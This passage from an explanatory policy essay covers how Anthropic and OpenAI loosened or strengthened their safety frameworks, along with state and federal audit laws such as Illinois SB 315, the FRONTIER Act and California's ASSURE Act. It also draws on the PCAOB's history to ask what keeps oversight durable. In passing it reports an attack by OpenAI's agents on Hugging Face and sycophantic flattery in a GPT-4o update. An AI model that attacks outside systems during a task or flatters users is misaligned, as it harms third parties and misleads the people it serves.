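The new version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), also provides for a safety roadmap, regular risk reports and external reviews of those reports, measures that Anthropic said would "increase the transparency and accountability of our decision-making" (Anthropic, 2026). *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), from July, kept all three. METR has since used a review of this kind to contradict Anthropic on whether Anthropic's models had crossed a warning threshold. Outsiders can therefore now learn more about Anthropic's risks, but the company no longer promises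 to stop if the risks become too great.

OpenAI had prepared for the same problem in April 2025, when it revised its Preparedness Framework to say that if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The revision also added reports on how well OpenAI's safeguards work.

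The same revision dropped OpenAI's requirement to test whether its models could spread disinformation and undermine democracy, according to Fortune (2025). The company said it would deal with this through its terms of service and by monitoring how people used its models. This risk is closer to a commercially driven harm than most others in these frameworks, since a persuasive chatbot can also be good at selling things or keeping users. The test would not necessarily have caught the flattery in the GPT-4o update, which OpenAI released later that month.

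Companies also strengthen their rules, often after something has gone wrong. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI announced several changes to its safety practices and said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. The company gave two reasons: its agents' attack on Hugging Face and its finding that a forthcoming model might have reached a critical level of cybersecurity capability. Congress likewise acted on auditing after Enron, when public attention was highest.

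Laws have begun to make some of these promises harder to abandon. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework that explains how its practices fit California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice (OpenAI, 2026). Under SB 53, a large developer can still change its framework, even to delete a promise to pause, but it must publish the new version with a justification.

### Why OpenAI supports audit laws

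OpenAI endorsed SB 315, Illinois's audit law. It called the act "one of the strongest frontier AI safety laws in the country", according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026). On 15 September 2026, it also backed parts of the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress that would require independent audits of the largest AI companies. OpenAI had never before supported such a federal requirement, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (2026).

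OpenAI may want rules that also bind its rivals. An audit takes time and can delay a release, so a company that volunteers for one risks falling behind those that don't. A law that applies to all of them removes much of this disadvantage. Anthropic's explanation for dropping its pause fits this reading, as do remarks by the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, wrote in December 2026 that industry standards "aren't enough on their own".

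But OpenAI may also want mild rules that displace stricter ones. The frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois are nearly identical apart from the audits. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* (2026) reports that they cover only the most severe harms and that only attorneys general can enforce their main duties. OpenAI treats them as the basis of a national standard, an approach it calls "reverse federalism". Such a standard would not regulate a chatbot's advertising or engagement targets. Technology companies have also helped weaken these laws. Winshell's *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (2025) reports that California legislators weakened SB 53 after industry lobbying.

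The Illinois endorsement is slightly better evidence for the first reading, because SB 315 overrides no other law and added an audit duty that advocates had failed to get in California or New York. Still, neither the audits nor the fines would cost a company of OpenAI's size much. Support for the federal bill is weaker evidence of motives, because a company could want the audits, the uniform national rules the bill promises, or both.

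A company's motives for supporting a law matter most while legislators are still writing it, when the company can ask for exceptions. Once the law is in force, the company has to comply even if it has changed its mind.

### Federal override and the ASSURE Act

The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan congressional draft released in June 2026, would require audits of the leading developers twice a year and suspend state laws on AI development for three years. Labour unions and consumer advocates objected, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) said the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

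The FRONTIER Act, which its sponsors drew from this draft, followed on 23 July (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). It sets duties by developer size, including risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports. The sponsors say uniform national standards would avoid a patchwork of state rules (Ripon Advance, 2026, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*).

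On 7 December 2026, California Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the ASSURE Act, which would build on SB 53 with tougher rules. According to her office's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), developers had disclosed many of the summer's incidents voluntarily, and it is unclear whether SB 53 required them to report even the Hugging Face attack. The bill would require developers to report such incidents within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk.

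The ASSURE Act would also place state-assigned evaluators inside developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development. Illinois's law and the current voluntary arrangements let developers choose their own evaluators. Under the Act, state officials could order a company to suspend a model's training, use or release. OpenAI's position on this bill will therefore be more revealing than its support for Illinois's law.

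| Measure | Main provisions | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yearly outside audits of large developers | Law; audits begin in 2028 |
| Great American AI Act | Audits twice a year; three-year override of state laws on AI development | Draft, not formally introduced |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Independent audits, incident reports, national standards | Introduced in the House in July; not law |
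| ASSURE Act (AB 1) | State-assigned evaluators, faster reporting, emergency orders | Introduced in California on 7 December |

Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that 11 AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but no AI bill had reached the House floor by mid-September. Bills that have not passed when the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027 will lapse, so the FRONTIER Act's sponsors will probably have to reintroduce it.

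In December 2025, the White House tried another way to override state laws, directing the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal reporting standard for AI models. The law firm Crowell & Moring thinks it is uncertain whether such a standard could displace state laws without clear authority from Congress.

If Congress adopted the June draft as written, it could conflict with some of California's proposals on testing and controlling AI development, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). The effect on commercially driven harms is harder to predict. Newsweek describes the draft as overriding state laws that specifically regulate the development of models. California's limits on children's chatbot sessions might therefore survive, because they regulate how companies offer a product, though a company would have good reason to argue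 otherwise in court.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, strongly endorses the ASSURE Act, provided that legislators fix its technical problems. The bill concentrates on catastrophic risk. Another new Californian bill, AB 11, is closer to the commercial problem because it would forbid companies to sell sensitive personal information to third parties or share it with them. It might still allow a chatbot company to use that information for its own advertising system.

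### What helps oversight survive

The PCAOB's fee protected it from the firms it inspects but not from the SEC, which oversaw an 18.4% cut in a single year. A levy on AI developers would be safer if the law set it as a share of revenue and required the legislature's consent to lower it. But a guaranteed income can also pay for waste, as the PCAOB's critics alleged, so someone would still need to review the spending.

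Duties that legislators wrote into law have lasted better than those the regulator chose for itself. The PCAOB still inspects the largest firms every year and publishes the results because Sarbanes-Oxley requires both, but its board could close the investor office and amend the quality-control standard without asking Congress. Illinois wrote its yearly AI audit into law. California left the criteria for AI auditors to a state agency, which can update them as methods improve but could also relax them.

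A legal duty that binds competitors also removes the reason Anthropic and OpenAI gave for loosening their promises. But the duty has to cover the right competitors, and a high revenue threshold would leave out small makers of AI companions.

Published results make it easier to notice when oversight weakens. Kramer could question the PCAOB's 8% figure only because the law had required the board to publish comparable reports for years. AI regulators could publish how often each auditor gives negative conclusions and disclaimers, and the results of any re-checks. If the results suddenly improved, somebody would then at least ask why.

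Oversight also needs people who care about what it finds. Investors lose money when audits fail, and Kramer suggests that the independent directors who hire auditors ask what changed between the draft and final inspection reports. People harmed by a chatbot or a scam ad are more scattered, and many never learn what the company knew. Careful businesses could be useful allies, since a platform that pays to verify its advertisers gains when a regulator makes its rivals do the same. Nobody else can take over a case under the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois if the attorney general loses interest.
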